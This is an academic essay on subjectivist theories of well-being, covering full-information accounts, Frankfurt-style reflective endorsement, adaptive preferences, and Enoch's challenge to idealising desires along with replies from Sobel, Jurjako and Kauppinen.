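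In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu offers a reply that keeps this connection. Rosati complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts those ideals among her motivations. This would help a blunt man who already wishes he were kinder, but not one who is proud of being blunt. According to gwern, Beaulieu also argues that someone with enough memory could appreciate quite different viewpoints. Norlin agrees that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine a fully informed adviser leads to vexing problems, not that such an adviser is impossible.

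Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases in which information clearly improves a desire. For example, a philosopher who dreams of being a lifeguard becomes less keen when he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Full-information theories build on the intuition that information improves desires, and on the internalist intuition that a person's good must be able to motivate him. Loeb claims that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions.

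By gwern's account, Loeb also objects that learning enough might take lifetimes and that new information might keep changing the verdict. He thinks limiting the information to the science of the day, as Brandt does, makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. On Brandt's view, if a feverish patient in 1600 wanted bloodletting and the medicine of the time supported it, it would have been good for him, though it would be bad for a patient with the same fever now.

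### Asking the adviser for less

Several defenders think that Sobel and Rosati demand too much. Gwern rejects the requirement that the judge of lives must never err, because any moral theory would sometimes fail it. Stephen Campbell, in a master's thesis that gwern discusses, would have the judge compare lives two at a time and use points to break ties. Campbell asks only that the ranking be accurate, not perfectly precise, as we would expect of a ranking of ice cream flavours. Some comparisons are also easy. A commenter on gwern's post gives the example of Alice, who spends her only day alive reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons.

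Nadia's case is hard because her two informed selves give clear answers that contradict each other, not because their answers are imprecise. The commenter torekp suggests that where informed versions of a person disagree, her two possible lives may be incomparable, and that this need not be any more of a problem for a theory than borderline cases are for a definition of baldness. This avoids choosing between Nadia's desires, but it gives her no answer about the decision that matters most to her.

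A theorist could also require less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which "full information" means everything a person is capable of knowing. A defender of this account would then need to specify what Nadia can know while remaining Nadia. A strict limit would exclude experiences that might transform her, and so favour desires close to the ones she already has.

Shemmer reads Railton as allowing the informed self to give only advice that he could publicly justify. Shemmer holds that this version can escape Sobel's and Rosati's objection, though he leaves the argument for another occasion. It might escape because an adviser who may not rely on private experience does not need to compare what every life feels like from the inside. Shemmer also notes that even a fully informed person learns something from each further moment of life, so his desires can go on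 changing. If his advice changed with them, there would be no fixed fact about what is good for the actual person. The advice stays fixed only if it starts from the actual person's own aims and adds public information about how to achieve them.

Shemmer illustrates the drawback of this reading with an example about a film. A man in the mood for an action film goes to see the latest James Bond, which is good of its kind. Watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. His informed self knows this from having seen the film, but no evidence the man could have checked beforehand would have justified advising him to see a drama. So on this reading the drama was not better for him, although most people would say it was. The informed self can give a definite answer only because it leaves out what the man could learn solely by experience, which is the kind of information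 Sobel thought indispensable.

### Choosing among the informed selves

Subjectivists can instead accept that a person has many informed selves who disagree, and look for a way to decide between them. The woman who wants both a life at sea and a life at home with her children has one informed self who commands a ship, another who teaches sailing near home, and a third who has given up the sea without regret. Subjectivists cannot rank these selves by coherence, because all three are coherent. They might prefer the self who keeps most of the woman's present desires, but they would have to decide whether to measure this by the number of desires, their strength or how long she has had them. They would also need to explain why closeness to her present desires matters, when the defects in those desires were the reason for idealising.

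A democratic solution gives each informed self a vote. Suppose that, of seven selves, three rank the ship first, teaching second and home last. Two rank teaching first, then home, then the ship, and two rank home first, then teaching, then the ship. If each self votes only for its favourite, the ship wins with three votes, although the other four selves all put it last. On a Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, teaching wins with 9 points to 6 for each of the others. The desires and the information are the same in both elections, so the voting rule decides which desire wins. The result might also fail to move the woman, although subjectivists wanted a person's reasons to be things that could move her. Her informed selves may have voted for teaching for reasons that contradict one another, and she could hardly work out the count for herself.

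On a trusteeship solution, the actual woman decides which of her informed selves she would choose to be, supposing she knew about them all. She then has reason to do whatever that self would want her to do. The chosen self acts as a trustee because it pursues her interests by its own judgement and may overrule her present wishes. She is free to choose any of the candidates, since all are equally informed and coherent. If she picks the ship's captain and later drifts towards teaching, she can't justify the change just by pointing out that the teacher was once a candidate, because her later informed selves start from a life that includes her commitment to the sea and whatever she has invested in it.

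Defenders of trusteeship give the final say to the actual person, which may seem odd because her ignorance and weakness of will made idealisation necessary. They reply that idealisation has already removed the options that rested on ignorance or confusion, and that the remaining options are all rationally permissible, so the choice among them is up to her.

This means that information only rules out some desires, and a choice settles which of the rest count. A subjectivist can accept this more comfortably than most, because the woman makes the choice herself and nobody else judges which life is worthier. But the theorist has still decided that the woman's present self chooses, not her self of next year. Parfit's addict, asked in the morning, might choose an informed self who is content to go on taking the drug. If the theorist makes him wait until the craving passes, she has added another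 condition, and she needs a reason to trust the calmer choice. The woman must also learn about her candidates before she can choose, in words or pictures and in some order, and like Nadia, she may favour the one she hears about first.

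## Does reflective endorsement let people choose which of their desires count?

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of having or acting on one of her own desires. It is easier for her than choosing among her informed selves, which requires learning about lives she has never led. She only has to decide which of her existing desires she approves of. If she makes that decision, the theorist doesn't seem to need a list of worthy desires, or even a list of facts she must know first. Some proposals for AI systems use endorsement as a norm.

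### Three addicts and a father

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He focused on one kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, which someone has when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them better, without ever wanting it to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

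Frankfurt compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

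The essay was about free will and moral responsibility, and an account of those need not tell us which desires give reasons. Frankfurt (2005) addressed that question later, in his Stanford lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. He argues that a desire does not give a person a reason just by occurring in him. It gives him a problem, because he has to identify with the desire or disown it. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to shoot the son he loves comes from nowhere and horrifies him. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that he has even a weak reason to shoot, outweighed by stronger reasons not to.

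This also deals with Quinn's radio man, as long as he regards his urge as a kind of tic. But if he accepts the urge, then on Frankfurt's account he has a reason to turn on radios, even though he still doesn't want to hear anything. Quinn would presumably reply that the urge remains pointless even if the man approves of it.

People never review most of their desires. Frankfurt thinks that people accept most of what they find in their own minds without noticing, and he counts this as identification, so a desire can count as endorsed even if the person has never considered it. A theorist could instead count only the desires a person has examined, which would exclude most everyday desires, such as wanting toast for breakfast. In either case, the theorist chooses the rule, not the person whose desires are being counted. Frankfurt also holds that animals and small children cannot treat anything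 as a reason, because they simply follow their strongest impulse. A theory of well-being could hardly follow him on this, because a hungry baby is better off fed even though it has never endorsed its hunger.

### Lewis on valuing and Korsgaard on identity

David Lewis combined endorsement with a form of idealisation in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict may desire the daze his drug gives him without valuing it, because he would rather not desire it. Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether solitude is a value, a woman would imagine, as vividly and thoroughly as she could, what living alone would be like, and then ask herself whether she wanted to want it.

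Lewis's account relies on imagination, so it faces the difficulties that Velleman and Sobel found in full-information tests. Lewis also had to say who "we" are, because if people would not all want to want the same things, what counts as a value depends on whose dispositions he consults. Frankfurt leaves open whether his account should refer to what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and says that the account could easily accommodate this change.

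In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argued that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it. They answer by consulting a practical identity rather than a further desire. A practical identity is a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. Suppose a nurse near the end of a long shift wants to skip her last patient. She asks whether she could do that and still be the nurse she takes herself to be. If she couldn't, the impulse gives her no reason to do so.

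But some people value themselves as members of the Mafia, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in a commentary printed in the same book. Korsgaard replied that a person needs particular identities only because she is a human being who needs reasons to act. Anyone who values a particular identity must therefore also value her own humanity, and then everyone else's. On this view, a mafioso who reflected far enough would give up his role, although until then his code does bind him in a sense. If this argument works, reflection excludes the mafioso's murderous loyalties without anyone having to exclude them beforehand. The argument depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's, which many philosophers reject.

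Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, does not share Korsgaard's view that reasons depend on practical identity. She allows that someone whose ideal is to be a good enough hit woman could see facts as reasons in light of that ideal, yet be profoundly mistaken about what those facts support. Buss also thinks that adopting an ideal involves assuming that it is a good way to be. If so, people who endorse a desire usually think they have noticed something about it, not that their endorsement makes it worth satisfying. A subjectivist can accept this as a description of how people think, but must then say that the endorsement counts even though the assumption behind it is either false or true only because of the endorsement.

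### Why should a second-order desire win?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why anyone must care about her second-order desires. They are simply more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person might be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton addict is to which of his cravings wins.

Suppose Daniel wants another glass of wine. He wants this desire not to move him, because his parents taught him that drinking is vulgar. He also wishes that this prim attitude influenced him less. If the highest-order desire always takes priority, he should pour the wine, at least until he has doubts about that wish too. If the second-order desire always takes priority, we need to explain what is special about the second order. The essay *Desire's Own Reasons* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who judges desires by second-order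 desires. Either a third-order desire makes the second-order one correct, which starts a regress, or some other feature of the second-order desire does, in which case that feature is the standard.

Watson suggested such a feature. He distinguished what a person desires from what she values. On his account, her values are the principles and ends she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby places no value on drowning it. Watson also thought Frankfurt had the order of deliberation wrong. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only then, if at all, which desire they want to be moved by. If Daniel thinks driving his friend home is worth staying sober for, this gives him his reason to stop drinking and explains why he wants not to be moved by his thirst.

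A judgement that something is worth doing has a better claim to authority than another desire does. But using this idea creates a problem for subjectivists, because Watson ties valuing to thinking something good. If Daniel's thought that sobriety is good is what makes it good for him, he cannot be wrong about it while he is calm and honest with himself, yet calm and honest people seem able to get such things wrong. The words "cool" and "non-self-deceptive" also specify whose verdict counts, much as Harsanyi did when he required a state of mind conducive to rational choice.

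### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt's 1971 essay already contained a reply to the regress. He wrote that someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. No question remains about whether he wants to want to want it. Watson found this arbitrary because it seemed to amount to a refusal to go any further, and a person can refuse just as firmly out of stubbornness as out of wisdom.

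Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his idea of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and tried to explain it by comparison with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could go on checking the total forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once her results agree and she has no reason to expect another check to differ. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating a desire when she finds no conflict and expects none.

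If a person's attitudes agree when she reflects on a desire, she has good reason to think that further reflection would leave her verdict unchanged. Checking a sum can also give her reason to think her answer is correct, because the correct total doesn't depend on what she decides. Checking can still miss an error, since a clerk who believes that seven eights are fifty-four will get the same wrong total every time. If no fact independent of her decision settles which desires count, agreement among her attitudes shows only that they are stable.

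In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt explained identification as satisfaction. According to Peeters, he defined satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists only in the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A man who wants to be moved by his love of his work is satisfied if he has no inclination to change his state of mind. He does not need a third-order desire to want this, or even a decision to keep wanting it.

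Satisfaction stops the regress because the absence of a tendency is not another attitude that somebody must approve. But it also gives the person a smaller role. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that in Frankfurt's later work, identification means acceptance and does not require approval. Frankfurt writes that a person may consent to her motives in "weary resignation". Someone too tired or discouraged to want to change would then be identified with whatever moves her. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, rejects the satisfaction account because it rests on the person's own attitudes to her desires, and looks for an objective test instead. Under such a test, a person's attitudes would no longer fully determine which of her desires count.

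We also need to explain why her contented state should have authority over a desire that it leaves out. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* includes the example of someone whose most urgent intrinsic desire is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. Having the desire does not make it a rational standard by which to judge himself. Frankfurt replies, in effect, that nobody can judge what to care about from a neutral position. A person must already care about something before anything can matter to him, and he cannot help caring about some things. For example, children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love is not based on a judgment that the children are valuable.

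If Frankfurt is right, the search for a higher authority on which desires count ends with things a person cannot help loving, such as her children and being alive. This is a reasonable place to stop, because she has no other point of view from which to reject all of these concerns at once. But she has not chosen them, since Frankfurt says that love is not under the immediate control of the will. On his account, then, people at the deepest level discover which desires count rather than choose them.

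### Swapping the cruel desire and the kind one

Colin wants to humiliate his younger brother at a family dinner. He wishes he didn't want this, and he wants his affection for his brother to govern what he does. Vera wants to warn a junior colleague that their boss is planning to sack him. She thinks kindness has held her back for years, wishes she were ruthless, and wants her ambition to keep her quiet.

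| | Desire the person disowns | Desire the person endorses | What endorsement implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | To humiliate his brother | To treat him affectionately | His cruelty gives him no reason |
| Vera | To warn her colleague | To protect her career | Her kindness gives her no reason |

Colin's result seems right and Vera's seems wrong, but the two cases have the same structure. Frankfurt calls the unity of a free will "purely structural" and says it implies nothing about what the person desires. His 1971 essay does not restrict the grounds for a second-order volition, which may be capricious. It mentions people who intend to be nasty but are moved by kindness, and treats this as a violation of their higher-order desires. So anyone who accepts Colin's result because he disowns his cruelty must also accept that Vera's kindness no longer counts.

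Even in Colin's case, endorsement may not correctly explain why his desire to humiliate his brother doesn't count. Suppose he comes to enjoy his spite and stops wishing to be rid of it. On the endorsement view, the desire would then start to count, although the humiliation would be just as painful. If we think the desire still gives him no reason to act on it, his earlier wish to be rid of it cannot have been what ruled it out. That wish does explain why giving in would have left him at odds with himself, which matters to how well his life goes. Endorsement explains this conflict better than information does, because Colin was not missing any facts.

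Subjectivists can accept that Vera's desire to warn her colleague gives her no reason to do so, and add that other people may still blame her for staying silent. They can also look for another desire that she does endorse, such as a wish for her colleagues to trust her. Or they can follow Lewis and predict that she would not want to be ruthless if she vividly imagined what it involves. Some desire theorists have the same hope about the well-informed sadist. The prediction may be right, but Vera might also dwell on the promotion when she imagines being ruthless.

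Frankfurt does set one limit on what people can intelligibly care about. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical error, but he calls anyone who has it volitionally irrational, because normal people could not bring themselves to make that choice. This limit comes from what human beings cannot help caring about, and it doesn't rule out Vera's ruthlessness at the office, which normal people could bring themselves to choose.

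People's judgements suggest that the content of a desire influences whether they count it as part of someone's true self. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self. He then reverses the case, so that Sandra is averse to heroin and wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it. Knobe reports that people tend to place the good desire in a person's true self whether or not she endorses it. In a third case, Sandra keeps reading about one university subject while believing she should concentrate on another, and neither subject seems better. Most people then think the urge she rejects is closer to her true self.

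These findings are about where people locate the self, not what gives a person a reason. Someone might think Sandra's love of her first subject is more truly hers and still think she should study the second. But philosophers have often used unwilling addicts to make endorsement seem authoritative, and Knobe's reversal undermines that use. Readers may side with the addict's wish to abstain because they think heroin is bad.

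Disowning a desire can also do harm that the structure hides. Peeters describes a student who envies a rival's higher mark and chooses to identify with a desire to congratulate him. The student may do this because he wants to look like a good sport, both to himself and to others. Velleman compared Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict to the illness of one of Freud's patients, who loved and hated his father and became ill from repressing the hatred. Frankfurt answered that a person can disown a desire without hiding it from himself. Still, if Colin's spite comes from a real injury by his brother, he would lose something by treating it as meaningless.

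Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses a fictional case similar to Vera's. Mark Twain's Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, sympathy stops him, and he blames himself for weakness. Most readers think his sympathy is the better guide. The conscience that leads Huck to disown his sympathy came from the people around him, who kept slaves.

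### When people learn to want less

Deprivation can shape desires in the same way. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguished two ways in which people fit their desires to what they can get. In adaptive preference formation, a causal process that a person isn't aware of makes her want less, as happens to Aesop's fox. In what Elster called character planning, she deliberately trains herself to want something else, as the Stoic does.

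Elster also suggested a test based on freedom. If someone wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her desire. A woman who stays at home although she could easily take a job passes this test, while one whose husband would lock her in does not. Failing the test does not show that a preference is adaptive, because the second woman might prefer to stay at home even if she were free to take a job. The test depends on a person's options, so it can clear a desire whether or not she endorses it.

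Martha Nussbaum thought the problem went beyond hidden causes. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described severely malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it. Nussbaum did not think it is always bad for people to adjust their desires to their circumstances. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, are probably better off once they drop the idea. She distinguished the cases with a list of capabilities that every person should have, which includes bodily health and control over one's surroundings, and so covers clean water but not flying.

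Nussbaum's list gives the right answer about the villagers. It sets out what governments should make available, and people remain free not to use what is provided. But the list gives that answer by specifying what is important for people whether or not they want it, so a subjectivist cannot adopt it as the standard for which desires count.

Donald Bruckner (*In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, 2009) argued that many preferences can be rational even though people formed them to suit their options, and that a person's endorsement of her preference distinguishes the good cases from the bad. An injured runner who takes up swimming may come to love it and be glad that she does. Nobody should discount her love of swimming because an injury led to it. Adaptation alone is therefore no defect, and the runner's approval seems to be what makes her case unproblematic. But if the villager's circumstances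 had also taught her that women ought to put up with thirst, she might approve of wanting nothing better.

Outsiders can also be too quick to judge a desire defective. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil when they go out. They complained about the discomfort and the limits on their movement, but they also valued the standing the practice gave them. They had accepted the good and bad as a bundle because nobody offered the parts separately. Their desire to veil counts for something in a decision about what to do tomorrow, even if they would choose a different bundle if they could.

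Elizabeth Barnes raised a related worry in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Some disabled people say they would not want to lose their disability. Critics can dismiss this as adaptation, but people who aren't disabled have also grown used to the bodies they have. Unless the critics already assume that disability makes life worse, they need an independent reason to trust disabled people's contentment less.

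### Where the endorsement came from

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asked whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. Their rulers condition them from infancy to want what they will get and to approve of wanting it. Watson thought that brainwashing and indoctrination need a different treatment from compulsion. His own account in terms of values faces the same difficulty, as he admitted, because a regime that can shape what people want can also shape what they judge good when they reflect calmly.

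Parfit's addict shows how little endorsement helps when someone else controls both your desires and your attitudes towards them. Suppose that after the first injection, which creates the morning craving, you receive a second that makes you delighted to have the craving. You are now a willing addict, with no inner conflict, no tendency to change and, if the drug is thorough, an identity built around your daily dose. Any endorsement test based only on your present attitudes counts the craving, even though the person who injected you chose both the craving and your approval of it.

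Frankfurt accepts something close to this. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and allows that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. In the lectures, he says that what matters is a person's present effort to define and manage himself, not how he got into his situation. This is plausible as a view about responsibility, since nobody chooses the origins of her own character. It is much less plausible as a view about what is good for someone, because it would mean that a person who made you an addict could do you good simply by keeping you supplied with the drug.

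The obvious repair is to ask how the endorsement arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she attended to that process. Nothing may have impaired her capacity to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. You would presumably have resisted both injections, so what they produced fails the test. The swimmer's new enthusiasm passes, because she can review it and her injury without wanting to give the enthusiasm up.

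Christman's test works less well for Huck or the villager, because no single event gave them their attitudes. Whether Huck would have resisted his upbringing depends on which version of him we ask. The boy whose conscience his neighbours formed may see nothing wrong with how they formed it. A Huck who grew up elsewhere would object, but his different upbringing gave him different values. Christman can say that Huck's neighbours impaired his capacity to reflect, but to show this he would need a way to tell indoctrination from ordinary moral teaching, which also reaches children before they can assess it. He cannot rely on Huck's approval to draw that distinction, because the upbringing in question shaped what Huck approves of. If he appeals instead to the wrongness of slavery, he is using the content of Huck's attitudes to decide which of them should count.

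## Why correct desires at all if desires are what give reasons?

A subjectivist who denies that Vera's ambition gives her a reason to keep quiet has to overrule a desire she approves of having. Full-information theorists routinely overrule people's desires, and Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles them to. If desires make things good for a person, it is hard to see why the desires she would have under better conditions should override the ones she has, or what makes those conditions better.

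Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires give the right answers. Sobel offers two everyday cases in which they do better than actual desires. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the marriage would not be good for her because, unknown to her, the two are incompatible and it would fail. In the other, a man has no wish to try pineapple, though he would love it and it would be good for him. Enoch asks whether a subjectivist has any reason to consult informed desires besides their fit with cases like these.

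### A watch that sets the time

Someone checking the time wants a watch with a charged battery and a clean mechanism because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. Enoch asks us to imagine that it did. If a watch made it noon by pointing to twelve, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong, and its owner would lose her usual reason for charging it.

The argument against idealising goes like this:

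1. We normally improve the conditions under which something gives a reading because it will then track the facts more reliably.
2. This justification assumes that the facts are independent of the reading.
3. Subjectivists deny that there are independent facts about what is good for a person. Her desires, under the right conditions, are supposed to make things good for her.
4. Subjectivists therefore cannot say that better conditions help her desires to track what is good for her.
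5. They need some other justification for setting her actual desires aside, and it has to fit with whatever made subjectivism attractive.

Enoch thinks that the usual motives for subjectivism favour actual desires, which makes correcting them harder to justify. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that engages her, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both ideas to be about people as they are, not about better-informed versions of them. He suspects that if actual desires gave plausible results, no subjectivist would have idealised them.

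### Right answers and ordinary practice

A subjectivist might reply that getting the cases right is enough to justify the correction, just as scientists prefer theories that fit the data. Enoch answers that many theories could fit the same judgements about cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Someone who starts from actual desires and then adds a condition to exclude the petrol drinker has not explained why the theory should include that condition.

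David Lewis suggested a different defence, which appeals to how people already decide what is good for them. A couple thinking of moving to a remote island might spend a wet February week there before selling their flat. They trust what they want after that week more than what they wanted when they had only seen photographs. Lewis's ideal condition, full imaginative acquaintance, extends this practice as far as it can go.

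Enoch accepts that people do this but argues that a subjectivist can't use it to defend idealisation. The couple probably assume that the island either would or wouldn't be a good place for them to live, and that the week will help them find out which, so they treat their informed desires as evidence. A subjectivist thinks there is no independent fact for those desires to be evidence of, so on her view the habit rests on a mistake.

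A subjectivist can, however, admit that ordinary thought is mistaken and offer a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat subjectivists who revise our concepts in this way. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all offered their theories as roughly this kind of revision. But a revisionist has to decide which parts of ordinary thought to keep. If she keeps the couple's trust in first-hand experience and drops their belief in independent values, the habits she keeps will partly determine which desires count, and people acquired those habits while they believed in such values.

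### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best justification for correcting desires. A careful experimenter who wanted to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best would have him cleanse his palate between samples, check that he was equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that traces of toothpaste did not always spoil the same flavour. She could do this without knowing or caring which flavour would win. The precautions give the taster a more accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like, without presupposing any fact about which one he ought to prefer.

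On Sobel's account, idealisation informs a person's desires about what their objects would be like. There are already facts about what a marriage or a job would be like for her, and these are not yet facts about value. If she wants a job because she pictures it wrongly, then in one sense she wants only the job she imagines, though Sobel admits we can still properly say she wants the actual one. He argues that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, which gives a subjectivist a reason to prefer them whatever those desires turn out to be.

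He also denies that subjectivism favours actual desires by default. A traveller who asks local people where to eat does not find the desires she forms from their answers alien. A parent who tells a child to try something because he might like it appeals to the child's own tastes, even though the child does not want it yet. Williams plainly wanted to say that people sometimes fail to be moved by reasons they have, which he could not have said if only actual motivation could connect people with their reasons.

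Enoch suspects that idealisers rig the test. Sobel finds this odd, because critics usually complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, and anyone who wanted to guarantee certain answers would have chosen a more predictable test. Sobel's point about information is fair, but theorists can guarantee particular answers without predicting all of them. For example, Sidgwick rewrote his definition after thinking about the contented pig, and Harsanyi added a separate rule against malice.

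Sobel's justification is also narrower than most of the theories it might be used to defend. It supports giving people an accurate picture of their options, but it doesn't obviously support requiring them to be calm, to make their desires coherent or to rank whole plans of life. Nor does it discount the desire of a sadist who knows exactly what his victim's pain is like and wants to cause it. Sobel can accept this result, and it counts in his favour that he doesn't use the need for accurate information as a pretext for excluding cruelty.

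Sobel also does not resolve his own earlier doubt about whether such a well-informed judge is possible. After a few kisses, for example, another kiss would not feel like a first one, so nobody could accurately predict how every possible first kiss would feel.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, Enoch maintains his position. He again starts from the observation that philosophers who ground normative facts in our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. He asks for a justification of this choice even from philosophers who don't idealise. Donald Hubin counts only actual intrinsic desires, and Robert Noggle counts the desires a person identifies with more strongly. In a footnote that Sobel quotes from the 2005 article, Enoch says that both owe an explanation of why some desires count and others don't.

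The same demand applies to accurate desires. If a marriage had value of its own, knowing what it was like would help a person respond to that value. On subjectivism, nothing about the marriage matters for her until she wants it, so an accurate picture of it isn't yet an accurate picture of anything important. Sobel can reply that subjectivists want people to benefit from getting what they want, so they must settle what a person wants. This works well for the bride, whose desire has an unclear object. It works less well for the man who has never tried pineapple, because information would have to create his desire rather than clarify it. To count that new desire, Sobel must also claim that what would please someone already suits him.

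### Colour and daylight

Colour is a model of something that may depend on our responses but still takes good conditions to judge. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, points out that hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, whereas wavelengths of light lie along a line. Lights of different wavelengths can also look exactly alike. Some philosophers conclude that being red is tending to look red to people with normal vision in normal conditions. Others disagree, but Jurjako's argument requires only that the view is respectable.

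Suppose someone sees a BMW under orange lamps in a car park and is inclined to call it blue. She realises that the light is abnormal and waits to see the car in daylight. Even if colour depends on observers, she has good reason to wait, because her response in daylight settles what colour the car is. Jurjako similarly defines a fact as a reason for someone to do something if she would be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational.

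In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), Jurjako describes two ways of using this definition against Enoch. A subjectivist can grant that ordinary talk assumes independent reasons and revise that talk on scientific grounds, as one might revise ordinary talk about colour. Or she can deny that ordinary talk assumes such reasons, and here Jurjako cites surveys in which people's judgements about morality are not clearly objectivist. In both cases, he thinks the main purpose of idealising is to distinguish how things seem from how they are, so that a person can be wrong about her reasons.

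We need room for error, which justifies having some standard for which desires count, but not any particular one. Even a rule that counted only what a man wants after lunch on Sundays would let him be mistaken on Thursday about what he has reason to do. For colour, Jurjako suggests that evolution may explain why daylight is the right standard, because colour vision helped organisms find food and mates by day. A parallel answer about desires would favour whatever desires helped our ancestors reproduce, and few people would accept that as a guide to how to live.

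Jurjako describes a rational person as someone who avoids actions and thoughts that would defeat her own background concerns, keeps track of her surroundings and uses her powers of reflection appropriately. Much of this depends on concerns she already has, but "appropriately" adds a further standard, and Jurjako accepts that his notion of rationality is not free of norms. He keeps those norms minimal and does not expect all rational people to agree. As a result, he can explain the mistake of someone who wants to drink petrol because she thinks it is gin, but a consistent sadist would have nothing to correct.

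Attila Tanyi, one of Jurjako's critics, doubts that reasons can survive revision as easily as colours do. Daily life changes little if redness turns out to depend on human eyes, but reasons might lose their authority if they turn out to depend on human motives. Jurjako answers that they would lose only a necessary, mind-independent kind of authority, which he proposes to give up.

### Correcting desires to stay out of trouble

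Elections show that we can have good grounds for imposing conditions even when there is no independent fact to track. A club's votes make someone president, and no prior fact about who the president is could make a ballot accurate or inaccurate. Members still throw out votes that a candidate has bought, and they can justify this by the purpose of their elections.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, defends idealisation by appealing to purposes of this kind. Drawing on David Hume and Adam Smith, he observes that people who act on every desire get into trouble by their own standards, such as ill health, a broken marriage or garish wallpaper. They learn to discount the responses that cause it and to defer to people who avoid it. On his account, an ideal point of view is whichever one most reliably prevents a given kind of trouble, so using it doesn't require believing that it reveals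 truths about value.

Kauppinen describes several ideal judges because there are several kinds of trouble. We need an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator to avoid conflict between people, and an experienced, unprejudiced critic to avoid boredom and get more from art. A person serving her own long-term interests needs to gather information, consider how her actions will affect the satisfaction of her later desires, and make her attitudes more coherent. Kauppinen thinks that Sobel's justification covers at best one part of what serving her long-term interests requires, and cannot extend to moral or aesthetic value.

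This answers Enoch more completely than the others do, because it explains why we would want several corrections and not just more facts. But Kauppinen takes trouble to consist of outcomes that people do not desire and are motivated to avoid, so we must already know which desires to consult before we can say what counts as trouble. A man who drinks every night may regard the hangover as the problem in the morning and sobriety as the problem by evening. Parfit's addict is in no trouble if we go by his later desires. Most of us think something has gone wrong in his life, but to say so in Kauppinen's terms, we would have to give more weight to what he wanted before the injection.

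### Counting the desires people have

If none of these justifications is good enough, a subjectivist can stop idealising. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argued against an apparent consensus among desire theorists that actual desires do not determine well-being. Murphy claimed that a simple theory can deal with desires that rest on false beliefs, and that we have no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it.

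The woman who marries her sweetheart illustrates how this might work. She gets the marriage she wanted, but she also wants to laugh at breakfast, to have someone take her side and to look forward to coming home, and year after year she gets none of these. An actual-desire theorist can count the wedding as a gain and the following years as a much larger loss, without asking what she would have wanted if she had known. Hubin goes further and takes any disappointment with the marriage itself as a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically.

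Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, makes a similar case against Jurjako's theory of reasons. We don't need to imagine an idealised drinker to see that petrol won't satisfy a desire for gin. Reitsma would let any basic desire count, meaning one that doesn't derive from a further motive. Reitsma and Hubin still have to exclude derivative desires, and Enoch would ask them to justify doing so.

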